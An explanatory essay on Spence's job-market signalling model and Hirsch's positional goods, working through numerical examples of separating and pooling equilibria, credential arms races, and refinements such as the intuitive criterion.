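# Signalling and positional arms races: Spence's model and the competition for credentials and school places

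## Hidden ability, costly signals and positional goods

Signalling, in economics, means revealing something hidden by doing something visible and costly. Hiring is the standard example. Suppose a graduate in ancient history applies for a job in an insurance office. She and the employer both know that nothing she learned for her degree will help her settle claims. He still prefers her to a similar applicant who left school at eighteen, and she spent three years and a good deal of money on the degree because she expected employers to do so. Both may be acting sensibly. If people who settle claims well also find a degree easier to finish, the employer gets better staff by hiring graduates, and she gets a better job with a degree.

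The American economist Michael Spence worked out this argument in the early 1970s and later shared a Nobel prize for related work. His model explains why people spend resources to distinguish themselves. Explaining why they keep trying to outdo one another requires a different idea, the positional good, which the economist Fred Hirsch introduced in 1976. A positional good is, roughly, one that not everyone can have. Competition for credentials and school places often involves both signalling and positional goods, and people easily confuse the two.

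### Types, signals and equilibrium

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes hiring as an investment under uncertainty. The employer cannot measure an applicant's productivity before hiring and may not learn it for some time afterwards, since jobs take time to learn. A contract may also fix the pay in the meantime. Hiring is therefore like buying a lottery ticket, with the employer judging the odds from what he can observe about the applicant.

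Economists call the hidden trait, here ability, the applicant's type. Spence divided observable characteristics into signals, such as education, which a person can change at a cost, and indices, such as age, which a person cannot change. A criminal record is also an index, because the applicant can no longer change it by the time she applies. The cost of a signal includes time and mental strain as well as money. People may acquire a signal without thinking of it as one, for example by getting a degree because they have noticed that graduates earn more.

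*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes a game in which a sender learns her own type and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the type, and chooses an action, such as a wage. The same structure fits a careful driver who accepts partial insurance cover at a lower price, or a strong deer that grows antlers too burdensome for a weaker one. All these cases depend on the signal costing some types more than others. Spence pointed out that if a degree were as hard for able people as for everyone else, all applicants facing the same wages would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

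In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. In a hiring market, the employer's beliefs must also hold steady. Suppose he believes graduates are more able and pays them more. The more able applicants then take degrees, and the others decide the extra pay is not worth the trouble. He hires some of each, watches them work, and finds that the graduates are more able. So he keeps his belief and his pay scale, and next year's applicants face the same choice. Spence called such beliefs self-confirming.

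The belief need not be about anything the degree taught. In *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, lecture notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Autor asks students to imagine telling employers that schooling is useless. Employers would have no reason to change what they pay, as long as people with more schooling were still the better workers.

### Two accounts of why schooling pays

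Before Spence, economists mostly explained graduates' pay by human capital, the knowledge and skill a person can put to work. Gary Becker set out the theory in 1964 and Jacob Mincer extended it. In this theory, schooling is like buying a machine, which costs money now and raises output later.

Autor simplifies Mincer's version. A person who stays in school for one more year gives up a year's wage, w(0), and then earns w(1) every year afterwards. With an interest rate r, and a working life long enough to treat as endless, the extra pay is worth (w(1) − w(0))/r today. Everyone would stay on if that exceeded the lost wage, and nobody would if it fell short, so the two must be equal, which gives w(1)/w(0) = 1 + r. A year of schooling should therefore raise pay by about the rate of interest. Autor puts the American figure over the past century at roughly 5 to 10 per cent per year of schooling,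 about what the theory predicts.

This is weaker support for human capital than it looks. The signalling account makes no prediction about the interest rate, so the figure cannot be evidence against it. Autor's other points hold under both accounts: people with more schooling produce more, earn more, and get their schooling before they start work.

The disagreement is over what a graduate would have produced without the degree. Suppose graduates earn 50,000 a year and non-graduates 40,000, and employers pay all workers what they produce. The private return to a degree, the gain to the person who takes it, is 10,000 a year before costs on both accounts. The social return is the gain to society as a whole. If the degree gave the graduate her skills, society gains 10,000 a year of output. If it only revealed an ability she already had, she would have produced 50,000 without it, so society gains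 no output. Her pay is higher because employers no longer average her in with less able people, whose pay is lower for the same reason.

Spence's *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (1981) added a case in which all workers are equally productive but some jobs are more productive than others, and employers give the better jobs to people with more schooling. The table applies his three cases to the same figures.

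| Account | What determines output | If the graduate had skipped her degree | What her degree adds to total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Schooling | She would produce 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Pure signalling | Ability | She would still produce 50,000 | Nothing |
| Job rationing | The job | Someone else would produce 50,000 in her job | Nothing |

A statistician with data on schooling and pay would see graduates earning 50,000 and everyone else earning 40,000 in every row. The accounts differ only in the third column, which shows what would have happened if the graduate had skipped her degree. Nobody can observe that directly, because she did not skip it. The three effects can also operate together, and Spence thought they probably do.

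Signalling can have a social return if employers use the information to put people in suitable jobs. Spence had already accepted this objection in 1973, when he wrote that judging how wasteful the system is requires comparing it with the realistic alternatives for sorting people. In the 1981 chapter he worked through an example in which each kind of worker does best in a different job. The degree raises total output in that example, although its cost may still exceed the gain.

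### What Hirsch meant by a positional good

Hirsch was financial editor of *The Economist* and an adviser at the International Monetary Fund before he wrote *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), according to the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*. He wanted to know why economic growth so often disappointed the people it enriched. He argued that what he called the material economy can keep producing more as techniques improve, but the positional economy cannot. Once people have enough food and clothing, they seek things like leading jobs and houses in quiet suburbs, and growth does little to increase the supply of those.

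Hirsch gave two main reasons why positional goods stay scarce. The first is comparison with others, since a status symbol pleases its owner only because other people lack it. The second is fixed supply. Coastline and Old Master paintings are limited, but people want them for their own qualities and might want them just as much if nobody else did. Hirsch also discussed crowding, in which too many users spoil the good, as when a quiet resort becomes popular.

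Hirsch never gave a short definition, and later writers took up different parts of the idea. The economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use it for goods whose value to the holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution of that good. A library abstract of *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of Hirsch's book, describes the goods as valued, "directly or indirectly, because they are scarce".

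Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that all this misses the core of what Hirsch meant. On his reading, positional goods are scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least for some years. "Positional" then means that people get them through their rank in something else, usually money or qualifications. The best evidence for this reading is Hirsch's own examples, such as the foreshore, which people value because it gives them access to the sea.

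The choice of definition matters for education policy. Brighouse and Swift claimed that holding back the best-educated would make everyone below them better off in at least one respect. Tyssedal replies with an example in which ten candidates compete for three attractive jobs, and the number of jobs stays fixed whatever happens to their education. If the gaps in education narrow but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If all ten become equally educated, employers must choose in some other way, which may or may not favour those who used to come last.

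That reply seems right, and the fixed-supply reading does fit most of Hirsch's examples. But even on that reading, comparison matters more than the phrase "fixed supply" suggests. A factory can make any number of designer handbags but cannot make them all exclusive, so they count as positional only through the proviso about quality. In a line that Xiao (2026) quotes in *Allocating Positional Goods*, Hirsch also wrote that the value of his education depended partly on how much "the man ahead of me in the job line has". This is a comparison, though it matters only because there is a line. Xiao's examples include luxury goods, which are positional through status, and priority boarding, which is positional through limited capacity. The broad definition is more useful for credentials. It counts a good as positional if its value to the holder depends on how much of it others have, or if its supply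 is fixed so that one person's gain is another's loss.

### Five goods

A warm coat fails both tests. It keeps out the cold whatever the neighbours are wearing, and manufacturers can always make more. (A coat bought to impress is another matter.)

A front-row theatre seat is positional only because its supply is limited. The person sitting there may enjoy the view without thinking about the people behind, but the hall has only one front row. The reference entry *positional economy* lists front seats at the opera as an example. *Progress on Tiptoe*, The Harvard Crimson's 1977 review of Hirsch's book, shows how competition for a view can end with the example of a man at the circus who stands on tiptoe. Soon everyone else does too, and he gains nothing but sore calves.

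Literacy is mostly not a positional good. A person who can read a medicine label benefits whether or not the neighbours can read, and literacy becomes more useful as it spreads because there are more people to write to. But where few people can read, literacy can also help someone get a job as a clerk, and that advantage shrinks as more people learn.

A medical degree is partly a positional good. The training lets a doctor treat an infection, and the treatment works just as well however many other doctors there are. But her income and her chance of a coveted hospital post depend on how many others qualify and how well they did. If medical schools cap their intake, a place at one is also positional, even though most of the knowledge taught there is not.

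A place at the top-ranked school is positional for two reasons. The school has a limited number of desks, and only one school can rank first, so building more schools does not create more top ones. The writer Timothy B. Lee makes the same point in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), where he says that a richer country can put a car in every garage but cannot send everyone's children to Harvard. The teaching is easier to reproduce than the place. Donald Hirsch, a social policy consultant and Fred Hirsch's son, recounts in his contribution to the University of Ferrara notes that when MIT put its course materials on the web for anyone to use, it stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education.

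Education as a whole is therefore only partly positional. Donald Hirsch likewise argues that if modern economies need skill throughout the workforce, wider schooling can make everyone richer, and competition for it is not zero-sum. But he adds that the positional part may still grow. As more jobs depend on qualifications, a person's relative income depends more on them, and employers may keep using them as a filter even when they can no longer tell from them who suits the job. Tyssedal argues that when schooling was rare, almost any amount of it gave people an edge over others. In rich countries today, Tyssedal suggests, ordinary schooling may be so widespread that more of it does little to disadvantage others, while elite schooling still gives people that edge.

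### Signals without rivalry, and rivalry without signals

A signal need not be positional. Sobel mentions warranties as an example of a signal. A firm that makes reliable goods can afford to promise repairs because few customers will ask for them. If a rival with equally reliable goods makes the same promise, customers can still learn as much from the first firm's warranty as they did before.

In Spence's 1973 model, a degree does not lose value when more equally able people hold it. The employer pays the higher wage to everyone who reaches the required level of education, and when only the abler group does so, the relative size of the two groups affects neither that level nor the wage. This result depends on an assumption Spence made explicit, that a worker's output does not change with the number of similar workers hired. Able graduates would be worse off if less able people also held the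 degree, because employers would then pay less for it.

A positional good doesn't need to be a signal either. Someone buys a front-row ticket to see the stage, and the theatre can sell it to her without knowing what sort of person she is. Spence's rationing case is an example from the labour market. All the workers are equally able, so schooling reveals nothing about their ability, but they still acquire it because the better jobs are few and employers allocate them by schooling. If employers drew lots instead, output would be the same and nobody would bear the cost of the schooling. Spence admitted that the case is incomplete without a reason for the better jobs to stay scarce, and suggested that certain posts in a hierarchy are hard to duplicate.

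An arms race over credentials occurs only when the prize depends on relative standing. If an employer pays everyone who reaches a set level, applicants gain nothing by studying beyond it, however hard the others work, though the level itself may be wastefully high. But if ten applicants compete for three posts, the candidate ranked fourth can get one only by overtaking the third, who then has a reason to study more too. Hirsch described the result in the market for leading jobs as a lengthening obstacle course, on which people spend more years and money to reach posts that once took less of both.

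## Spence's model: thresholds, separation and pooling

In his 1973 paper, Spence argues from one numerical example, in which an employer cannot tell two groups of workers apart. Group I makes up a share q1 of the population, and each of its workers produces 1. Everyone else is in Group II and produces 2. Anyone can acquire education, and y measures how much a person has, counting both the level she reached and how well she did. Acquiring y units costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2. Education does not change how much either group's workers produce.

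All these amounts are easiest to read as totals over a working life. Autor suggests that the cost might be lower for more able people because studying is less of a strain for those who are good at it, and because scholarships tend to go to strong students.

The employer pays each applicant what he expects a person like her to produce. Spence assumed this, and *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) gives a common justification based on competition. If two buyers with the same information bid for the same thing, each has a reason to outbid the other until the price reaches what they both think it is worth. An employer who knows only the sizes of the two groups therefore pays everyone the average product, q1 × 1 + (1 − q1) × 2, or 2 − q1. With groups of equal size, this no-signal wage is 1.5.

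### From beliefs to wages and back

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education (the belief threshold) belongs to Group II and anyone with less belongs to Group I. He offers a wage of 2 at or above the threshold and 1 below it. Spence drew a loop from beliefs to wages, education choices, hiring and back to beliefs. The threshold is self-confirming if going round the loop once leaves the employer's belief unchanged.

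Under this wage offer, each applicant's only sensible choices are to get no education or to stop exactly at the threshold, y*. Any amount between zero and y* costs her something but still earns a wage of 1, and any amount above y* costs more but still earns 2.

If the groups are equal in size and the threshold is 0.8, a Group I member who reaches it keeps 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, more than the 1 she would earn otherwise. Reaching it costs Group II members even less, so everyone does. The employer is then paying 2 to people who produce 1.5 on average, and he has to revise his belief. A threshold of 2.5 fails because it is too high. Reaching it would cost even a Group II member 1.25, for a rise in pay of only 1, so nobody does. The employer pays everyone 1 and discovers that they produce 1.5 on average.

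A threshold of 1.5 separates the two groups. Group I members would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if they reached it, so they get no education and earn 1. Group II members keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1, so they get the education. The employer finds that the people he paid 2 produce 2 and the people he paid 1 produce 1, as he expected.

The general conditions take two lines. Group I stays at zero if

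1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.

Group II chooses y* if

2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 is therefore self-confirming. Each one gives a separating equilibrium, in which the two groups choose different amounts of education and the employer can infer a person's type from her education. There are infinitely many such equilibria, and neither condition depends on the share q1.

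In his 1981 chapter, Spence generalised these conditions to any productivities and costs. The threshold must be more than the pay gap divided by Group I's cost per unit of education, and less than the pay gap divided by Group II's. In the example, the gap is 1 and the costs are 1 and 1/2, so the threshold must lie between 1 and 2. If Group II produced 3 instead of 2, the gap would be 2 and the range would be 2 to 4. Studying would be no easier or harder for either group, but Group I members would now find it worth getting up to 2 units to pass for Group II, so Group II would have to get more than that.

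The employer can judge ability perfectly in this example because everyone in a group has the same education costs. Spence pointed out that if costs also varied at random within each group, some able people would have high costs and some less able people low ones, so the employer would make mistakes.

### Why the costs must differ

Suppose a unit of education cost everyone 1. Group I would stay at zero only if the threshold were above 1, and Group II would reach it only if it were below 1. No threshold meets both conditions, and the same is true for any other common cost. If education were harder for the more able group, the employer would be even worse off, because Group I would be more willing to get it and the well-paid, well-educated staff would be the less productive ones.

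The single-crossing condition generalises this requirement. An extra unit of the signal must cost higher types less than lower types. On a graph with education along the bottom and pay up the side, each line joins the combinations that one type of person finds equally good. A Group I line rises by 1 for each extra unit of education, because a Group I person needs that much more pay to make up for it. A Group II line rises by only 1/2. Because their slopes differ, a Group I line and a Group II line can cross only once, which gives the condition its name. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the scientific background to Spence's Nobel prize, notes that James Mirrlees used a closely related condition in his 1971 work, and economists often attach both men's names to it.

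Sobel explains that, under this condition, if a less able person is indifferent between a modest education with modest pay and a longer one with higher pay, an abler person strictly prefers the longer one. So as the threshold rises, the less able give up first, and there is a range of thresholds that only the abler still choose to meet. Kreps and Sobel show that, when the condition holds, a higher type never chooses less of the signal than a lower type in any equilibrium, though the two may choose the same amount.

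Whether the condition holds can depend on the job. Spence observed that a signal may be easier to acquire for people who are good at one kind of work but not for people who are good at another. A bookkeeping examination might help an employer choose an accounts clerk but not a salesman.

The condition may also hold for small amounts of a signal and fail for large ones. Chen, Ishida and Suen (2020), in *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, give the example of a worker who also takes a test at work. More able workers are more likely to pass, and anyone who passes is promoted regardless of reputation. A reputation for ability is therefore worth less to the most able workers, who will probably not need it. Their lower cost of signalling outweighs this at low levels of the signal, but not at high levels. With many types of worker, the less able types then choose different levels, which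 reveal their ability. Among the more able, pairs of different types choose the same level, so an employer who sees that level cannot tell which of the two types a worker is.

### Why different costs are not enough

Separation may be impossible even if education costs Group II less at every level. Spence showed this by supposing that education comes only in lumps of one or three units, when separation requires a level between 1 and 2. Three units would cost a Group II member 1.5, more than the 1 she could gain in pay, so she would not buy them. One unit would be worth buying, but a Group I member could buy it too without loss, because it would cost her 1, exactly what she would gain.

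Real qualifications come in discrete steps. A university may offer a one-year certificate and a three-year degree with nothing in between, and the certificate may be too easy to distinguish anyone while the degree is too expensive for anyone to take just to be distinguished. Spence thought that many potential signals in the market for loans fail in this way. A borrower could buy a house to impress a lender, but the cost is so far above the gain that nobody does it for that reason. A lender can therefore treat house ownership much like an index such as age.

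Spence noted that education might also fail as a signal if it raised productivity a great deal and cost little. Everyone would then get a lot of it, so it might no longer distinguish people.

### When nobody gets an education

In a pooling equilibrium, both groups choose the same amount of education, so the employer learns nothing from it. In the simplest case, everyone chooses none.

Suppose the employer still believes that anyone who reaches y* belongs to Group II, but now expects people below y* to be a mix of both groups in the same proportions as the population. He pays 2 at the threshold and 2 − q1 below it. A Group II member gets the education only if 2 − y*/2 is more than 2 − q1, so y* must be less than 2q1. For a Group I member, whose education costs twice as much, y* must be less than q1. If y* is above 2q1, nobody gets any education. The employer then hires from both groups, finds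 that they produce 2 − q1 on average, and has no reason to change his beliefs.

The employer never hires anyone with y* units of education, so he never tests his belief about such people. Spence called this a somewhat degenerate but acceptable form of confirmation, and thought the point had wider importance. An employer's beliefs may lead a whole group of people to look for work elsewhere, and he then gets no experience of them that could correct him. The outcome also doesn't require employers to link education with higher productivity. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' version, employers expect average productivity from everyone, whatever their education, so nobody acquires any.

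When the groups are of equal size, a threshold of 1.5 allows either pooling or separation. Everyone may stay at zero because 1.5 is above 2q1, which is 1, and the groups may separate because 1.5 is between 1 and 2. The workers, their costs and the pay for an educated person are the same in both cases. Only the employer's belief about people without education differs. If he takes them for a mixture of the two groups, he pays them 1.5, and education would raise an able person's pay by 0.5 but cost her 0.75. If he takes them all for Group I, he pays them 1, and the same education raises her pay by 1, so it is worth getting.

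### A requirement that everyone meets

The other kind of pooling is odder, because everyone pays for education and the employer still learns nothing. Suppose he believes that anyone below y* certainly belongs to Group I, and that people at or above it are a mixture. He pays 1 below the threshold and 2 − q1 from there upwards. A Group I member reaches it if

2 − q1 − y* > 1, which means y* < 1 − q1.

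Education costs Group II members half as much as it costs Group I members, so they will reach any threshold that Group I reaches. If y* is below 1 − q1, everyone gets exactly y* units of education. The employer hires them and finds that their average productivity matches that of the whole population, so he keeps his belief.

With equal groups, a threshold of 0.4 meets the condition. Everyone is paid 1.5. After education costs, Group I members keep 1.1 and Group II members keep 1.3. Anyone who skipped the education would save at most 0.4 but lose 0.5 in pay, so nobody does. If the employer dropped the requirement and still paid the average product, everyone would keep the full 1.5.

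Suppose every applicant for a clerk's job holds the same short certificate. The manager believes that only a poor worker would apply without one, so he offers lower pay to anyone without it. Applicants know this and get the certificate. The manager may notice that it doesn't help him choose between them, but since nobody applies without it, he never learns that an applicant who lacked it would probably have done the job just as well. Spence concluded that jobs can have stable prerequisites that convey no information and serve no function.

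This outcome can occur even when education costs both groups the same. If a unit cost everyone 1, both groups would face the condition that Group I faces now, and would still reach any threshold below 1 − q1. They would do so even though education could never separate them, because the single-crossing condition would fail. So employers' insistence on a qualification is not evidence that they learn anything from it.

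Such a requirement can be higher when less able workers are rare, because average pay is then higher and a person whom the employer takes for one of them loses more. If Group I is half the population, the threshold has to be below 0.5. If it is a tenth, average pay is 1.9 and the threshold can be anything up to 0.9.

A threshold between 1 − q1 and 2(1 − q1) would not be stable. Autor points out that only Group II would then get the education, and its members would produce 2 while earning 2 − q1, so rival employers would bid up their pay. If the groups were equal in size and the threshold were 0.8, the bidding would raise the wage to 2. Group I members would then want the education too, since they would keep 1.2, and the educated workers would soon be a mixture of both groups again, all paid 2.

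The weak point in the uninformative requirement is what employers believe about people who lack the qualification. Autor calls the equilibrium slightly strange, because the model does not specify what would happen if employers met a group of uneducated workers and found that they were average. Spence was writing when game theory was young, and his model did not deal tidily with beliefs about choices that nobody makes. In the general construction set out by later work, as Sobel describes it, everyone sends the same signal and the receiver treats any other signal as if it came from the least able type. This is an equilibrium as long as the least able would rather send the common signal than be recognised. Kreps and Sobel describe the receiver as using beliefs as a threat. Many different signals can support such an equilibrium, and economists have argued at length about which of these beliefs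 a sensible employer could hold.

### Who gains and who loses

The table shows what each person keeps after paying for education when the two groups are the same size. Output per person is 1.5 in every row.

| Outcome | Group I keeps | Group II keeps | Spent on education, per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets education | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Everyone gets 0.4 units | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Separation at y* = 1.1 | 1 | 1.45 | 0.275 |
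| Separation at y* = 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| Separation at y* = 1.9 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.475 |

Separation always hurts Group I, whose wage falls from 2 − q1 without signalling to 1. If the two groups are the same size, it hurts Group II as well. The threshold has to be above 1, so a Group II member spends more than 0.5 on education and keeps less than 1.5, which is the wage everyone would earn without signalling.

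Able people study anyway because none of them can get the no-signal wage by acting alone. If the threshold is 1.5 and a single able person skips her education, the employer takes her for Group I and pays her 1, less than the 1.25 she would otherwise have kept. Spence remarked that a coalition might profitably upset the arrangement. If every able person in one year's intake refused to study, the employer would discover that people without education produce 1.5 on average, and would raise their pay. But he would do so only after watching them work, so those who refused would earn 1 in the meantime and most of the benefit would go to later intakes.

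Raising the threshold makes this worse. As the table shows, going from 1.1 to 1.9 lowers each able person's net return by 0.4 and makes no difference to Group I. The employer learns nothing more, since he could already tell the groups apart perfectly at 1.1. In Spence's words, increases in the threshold "simply use up real or psychic resources".

Group II can gain from separation in some markets. Its members keep 2 − y*/2, which is more than the no-signal wage of 2 − q1 only if y* is below 2q1. Since y* is also above 1, this is possible only if q1 is more than a half, so that the able are a minority. Even then, the gain depends on the threshold. If Group I is 80 per cent of the population, the no-signal wage is only 1.2, because the able are averaged in with so many others. An able person keeps 1.45 with a threshold of 1.1, and is better off, but keeps 1.05 with a threshold of 1.9, and is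 worse off.

Spence showed that Group II can gain from separating if q1, Group I's share of the population, is greater than the ratio of Group II's cost per unit of education to Group I's. In his example that ratio is a half, so Group II can gain only if it is a minority. If education cost Group II only a tenth of what it cost Group I, Group II could gain even if it made up nearly nine tenths of the population.

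At the other extreme, *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) uses the same productivities and costs but considers a market where Group I, the less able workers, is extremely small. If Group I makes up 1% of workers, the no-signal wage is 1.99. Separation is still an equilibrium because the thresholds do not depend on q1, but it leaves each able worker with less than 1.5 after the cost of signalling. The able 99% would therefore give up more than a quarter of what they produce to avoid being confused with the other 1%.

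Autor ranks the outcomes by total welfare and puts the one with no education first, because output and total pay are the same in every outcome and only spending on education differs. This ranking holds only because the employer in the example cannot use the information education provides about workers to put them in more suitable jobs.

Autor also works through a case with many types of worker and a single qualification. Productivity is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A diploma costs 80 minus half of a person's productivity, so it costs 80 for the least able and 30 for the most able. Wherever the line between holders and non-holders falls, the people above it are on average 50 more productive than the people below, so a diploma adds 50 to pay. It is worth having for anyone whose cost is 50 or less, meaning those with productivity of at least 60. Diploma holders earn 80 and everyone else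 earns 30.

Without diplomas, everyone would earn 50. With them, a worker of productivity 80 earns 80, pays 40 for the diploma and keeps 40. The most able worker pays 30 and keeps 50, the same as without diplomas. Everyone else is worse off, and the 40 per cent who hold diplomas have spent an average of 40 each. The diploma is also less informative than education in the two-group example, because an employer who sees one knows only that the holder's productivity is between 60 and 100.

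### A requirement that rests on belief

A careers adviser would be right to tell a pupil that she needs 1.5 units of education to get a well-paid job, even though the job does not require that education and the employer did not choose the threshold for any reason to do with the work. He pays 2 to people with 1.5 units because the people he hired with 1.5 units produced 2, and they stopped at 1.5 because he started paying 2 at that level. A threshold of 1.2 would have lasted just as well if everyone had begun with it.

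The threshold in Spence's model does not limit how many people can meet it, whereas at a school with a fixed number of places, the lowest successful score depends on how well the other applicants do.

Spence also illustrates the model with an index, the applicant's sex. Suppose that the employer can see whether an applicant is a man or a woman, and that the share of able people and the costs of education are the same for both sexes. Sex by itself then does not predict productivity. But if the employer judges men by his experience of men and women by his experience of women, the market contains two separate feedback loops. A man's choice of education affects what employers believe about other men, but not about women.

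The loops for men and women can each settle at any threshold between 1 and 2, and nothing makes them settle at the same one. Spence gave the example of a threshold of 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. Able men and able women both earn 2, but after spending 0.55 and 0.95 on education, they keep 1.45 and 1.05 respectively. The employer need not be prejudiced. He believes that a woman with 1.5 units of education will produce 1, while he would expect 2 from a man with the same education. He never sees evidence against his belief about women, because able women get 1.9 units of education and the others get none.

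The two groups can even end up in different kinds of equilibrium. Suppose that half of each group is able, that the men separate at 1.1, and that the women all stay at zero and earn 1.5. Less able women earn more than less able men. Able men earn 2 but spend 0.55 on education, which leaves them with 1.45, slightly less than able women. An outsider who saw that women had no education and earned less than educated men might conclude that a lack of schooling was holding down their productivity, and look for the causes of that lack in the family or the school. Spence pointed out that this conclusion would be wrong in his model, because the differences in schooling and pay both come from the way information works in the market itself.

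Spence offered this as an argument about what is possible, without evidence that any actual difference between men and women arose in this way. He called the position of a disadvantaged group in such a market a lower level equilibrium trap, meaning a situation that, once people are in it, lasts for reasons internal to the market. An able woman facing the threshold of 1.9 cannot get out by studying less, because the employer would pay her 1, and he has no experience of able women with less education that would lead him to lower the threshold.

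## Which equilibrium should we expect?

Suppose one worker in ten belongs to Group I, so that q1 is 0.1 and output averages 1.9 per head. If nobody gets any education, workers spend nothing on signalling. If the groups separate, each able worker spends between 0.5 and 1, depending on the threshold, or between 0.45 and 0.9 per head of the whole workforce. All of these outcomes are possible in Spence's model, so signalling could use up anything from none to nearly half of what the workers produce.

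The outcome depends on what employers would infer from education levels that nobody currently chooses. When everyone else has no education, an able worker might get 0.15 units if she thought employers would take her for Group II, but not if she thought they would infer nothing from it. Game theorists have tried to narrow the range of equilibria with refinements, which are rules for discarding equilibria that rest on unreasonable inferences.

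### The cheapest way to separate

The least wasteful separating equilibrium has the lowest threshold that Group I will not choose to meet. In Spence's numbers that is 1 unit, which would cost a Group I member exactly what she would gain in pay, and economists usually assume that she then stays at zero. Able workers spend 0.5 and keep 1.5. This is called the least-cost separating equilibrium, or the Riley outcome, after John Riley, who singled it out in 1979. With more types, as Kreps and Sobel explain, one starts with the lowest type and gives each higher type the lowest level that the type just below would not copy.

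Competition between employers is one reason to expect it. If the threshold is 1.5, an able worker keeps 1.25. A rival employer could offer 1.9 to anyone with 1.1 units. Able workers would accept because they would keep 1.35, Group I members would decline because they would keep only 0.8, and the rival would make 0.1 on each hire. A similar offer undercuts any threshold above 1. *Reconsidering Spence* (Perri, 2014) reports that Spence had thought of this but doubted that employers had much incentive to do it.

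### The intuitive criterion

In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps reached the same outcome by restricting what employers may believe. Under their intuitive criterion, an employer who sees an unexpected level of education rules out every type that could not gain from choosing it, even with the best pay he could reasonably offer. If some remaining type is then sure to do better by choosing that level than in the equilibrium, the equilibrium fails.

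Suppose the threshold is again 1.5, but an applicant has 1.1 units of education. A Group I member with 1.1 units would keep only 0.9 even if she were paid as a Group II member, which is less than the 1 she already gets. Only a Group II member could gain by choosing 1.1, so the employer should pay this applicant 2. A Group II member would then keep 1.45 by choosing 1.1 units, compared with 1.25 at the threshold, so the equilibrium fails. The same argument rules out every threshold above 1.

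It also removes pooling at zero, where everyone earns 2 − q1. A Group I member could not gain from y units, even if the employer took her for Group II, when

2 − y < 2 − q1, which means y > q1.

A Group II member could gain when

2 − y/2 > 2 − q1, which means y < 2q1.

Any education level between q1 and 2q1 therefore breaks the pooling. With q1 = 0.1, everyone earns 1.9 under pooling. An applicant with 0.15 units of education would keep at most 1.85 if she belonged to Group I, and 1.925 if she belonged to Group II and the employer believed it. A Group II applicant could tell the employer that he ought to believe her, because she would have had no reason to get the 0.15 units if she belonged to Group I.

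The equilibrium in which everyone gets the same certificate, and employers learn nothing from it, fails too. If the groups are equal in size and the certificate requires 0.4 units, a Group I member who instead got 1 unit and a wage of 2 would end up with 1 rather than 1.1, while a Group II member would end up with 1.5 rather than 1.3. Only the Group II member gains, so the employer should conclude that anyone with 1 unit is able.

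With two types, only the Riley outcome survives the intuitive criterion. With three or more, the criterion is often too weak to rule out pooling, so theorists use a stricter rule called D1. Under D1, the employer also rules out a type if some other type would be tempted by every response that would tempt the first. This again leaves only the Riley outcome. Kreps and Sobel cite some support from biology: Alan Grafen found that the same separating equilibrium was the only evolutionarily stable one in a model of animal signals almost identical to Spence's.

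### The trouble with one per cent

In the Riley outcome an able worker keeps only 1.5, however few less able workers there are. If there were none, she would have nobody to distinguish herself from and would keep 2. Kreps and Sobel thought this was perhaps the least appealing feature of the result. In their example, 99 per cent of used cars are sound, but their owners must still offer long warranties to distinguish the sound cars from the rest.

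Joseph Stiglitz objected that the reasoning behind the intuitive criterion contradicts itself. Zeng illustrates the objection with Spence's numbers. Suppose q1 is 0.1 and able workers move to 0.15 units because employers will then recognise them. Employers must now conclude that anyone still at zero belongs to Group I, and pay her 1. But a Group I member facing a wage of 1 would rather get the 0.15 units herself and keep 1.85. Once both groups have moved, employers can pay only the average of 1.9. An able worker then keeps 1.825, which is less than she had at the start, so she has no reason to move.

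The criterion changes what employers believe about people with 0.15 units of education but holds the wage at zero education fixed at 1.9. This is a poor description of a market. Employers might not notice one applicant leaving the pool, but an argument that persuades one able worker to leave should persuade all of them. Cho and Kreps were aware of this difficulty and conceded in their paper that the criterion "is not completely intuitive".

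### Comparing whole equilibria

*Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1993) proposed a different test, called undefeated equilibrium. An employer who sees an unexpected level of education asks whether some people would choose that level in another equilibrium, and whether they would prefer that equilibrium to the current one. If so, the employer assumes the applicant is trying to move the market to that equilibrium, and judges his or her ability accordingly.

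When q1 is 0.1, pooling at zero education passes the test. Able workers get 1 unit of education in the Riley outcome, but they keep only 1.5 after education costs, against 1.9 when everyone pools at zero. In another equilibrium everyone gets 0.15 units and earns 1.9, but nobody prefers that to earning 1.9 with no education. The Riley outcome fails the test because both groups would be better off in the equilibrium where everyone gets 0.15 units.

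Group I always prefers pooling at zero, so pooling survives if Group II prefers it too. Group II does when 2 − q1 is more than 1.5, which means q1 is below a half. When q1 is above a half, an able worker gains by getting 1 unit of education and moving the market to the Riley outcome.

| Group I's share (q1) | Able worker keeps if pooled at zero | Able worker keeps in the Riley outcome | Spending per head under the intuitive criterion | Spending per head in the undefeated equilibrium |
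|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.5 | 0.495 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The intuitive criterion and the undefeated refinement disagree most when almost all workers are able. Under the intuitive criterion, spending per head is highest in this case, because almost all workers pay for a signal to distinguish themselves from the few who are less able. The undefeated prediction seems more believable here, at least when employers gain nothing from placing workers in different jobs.

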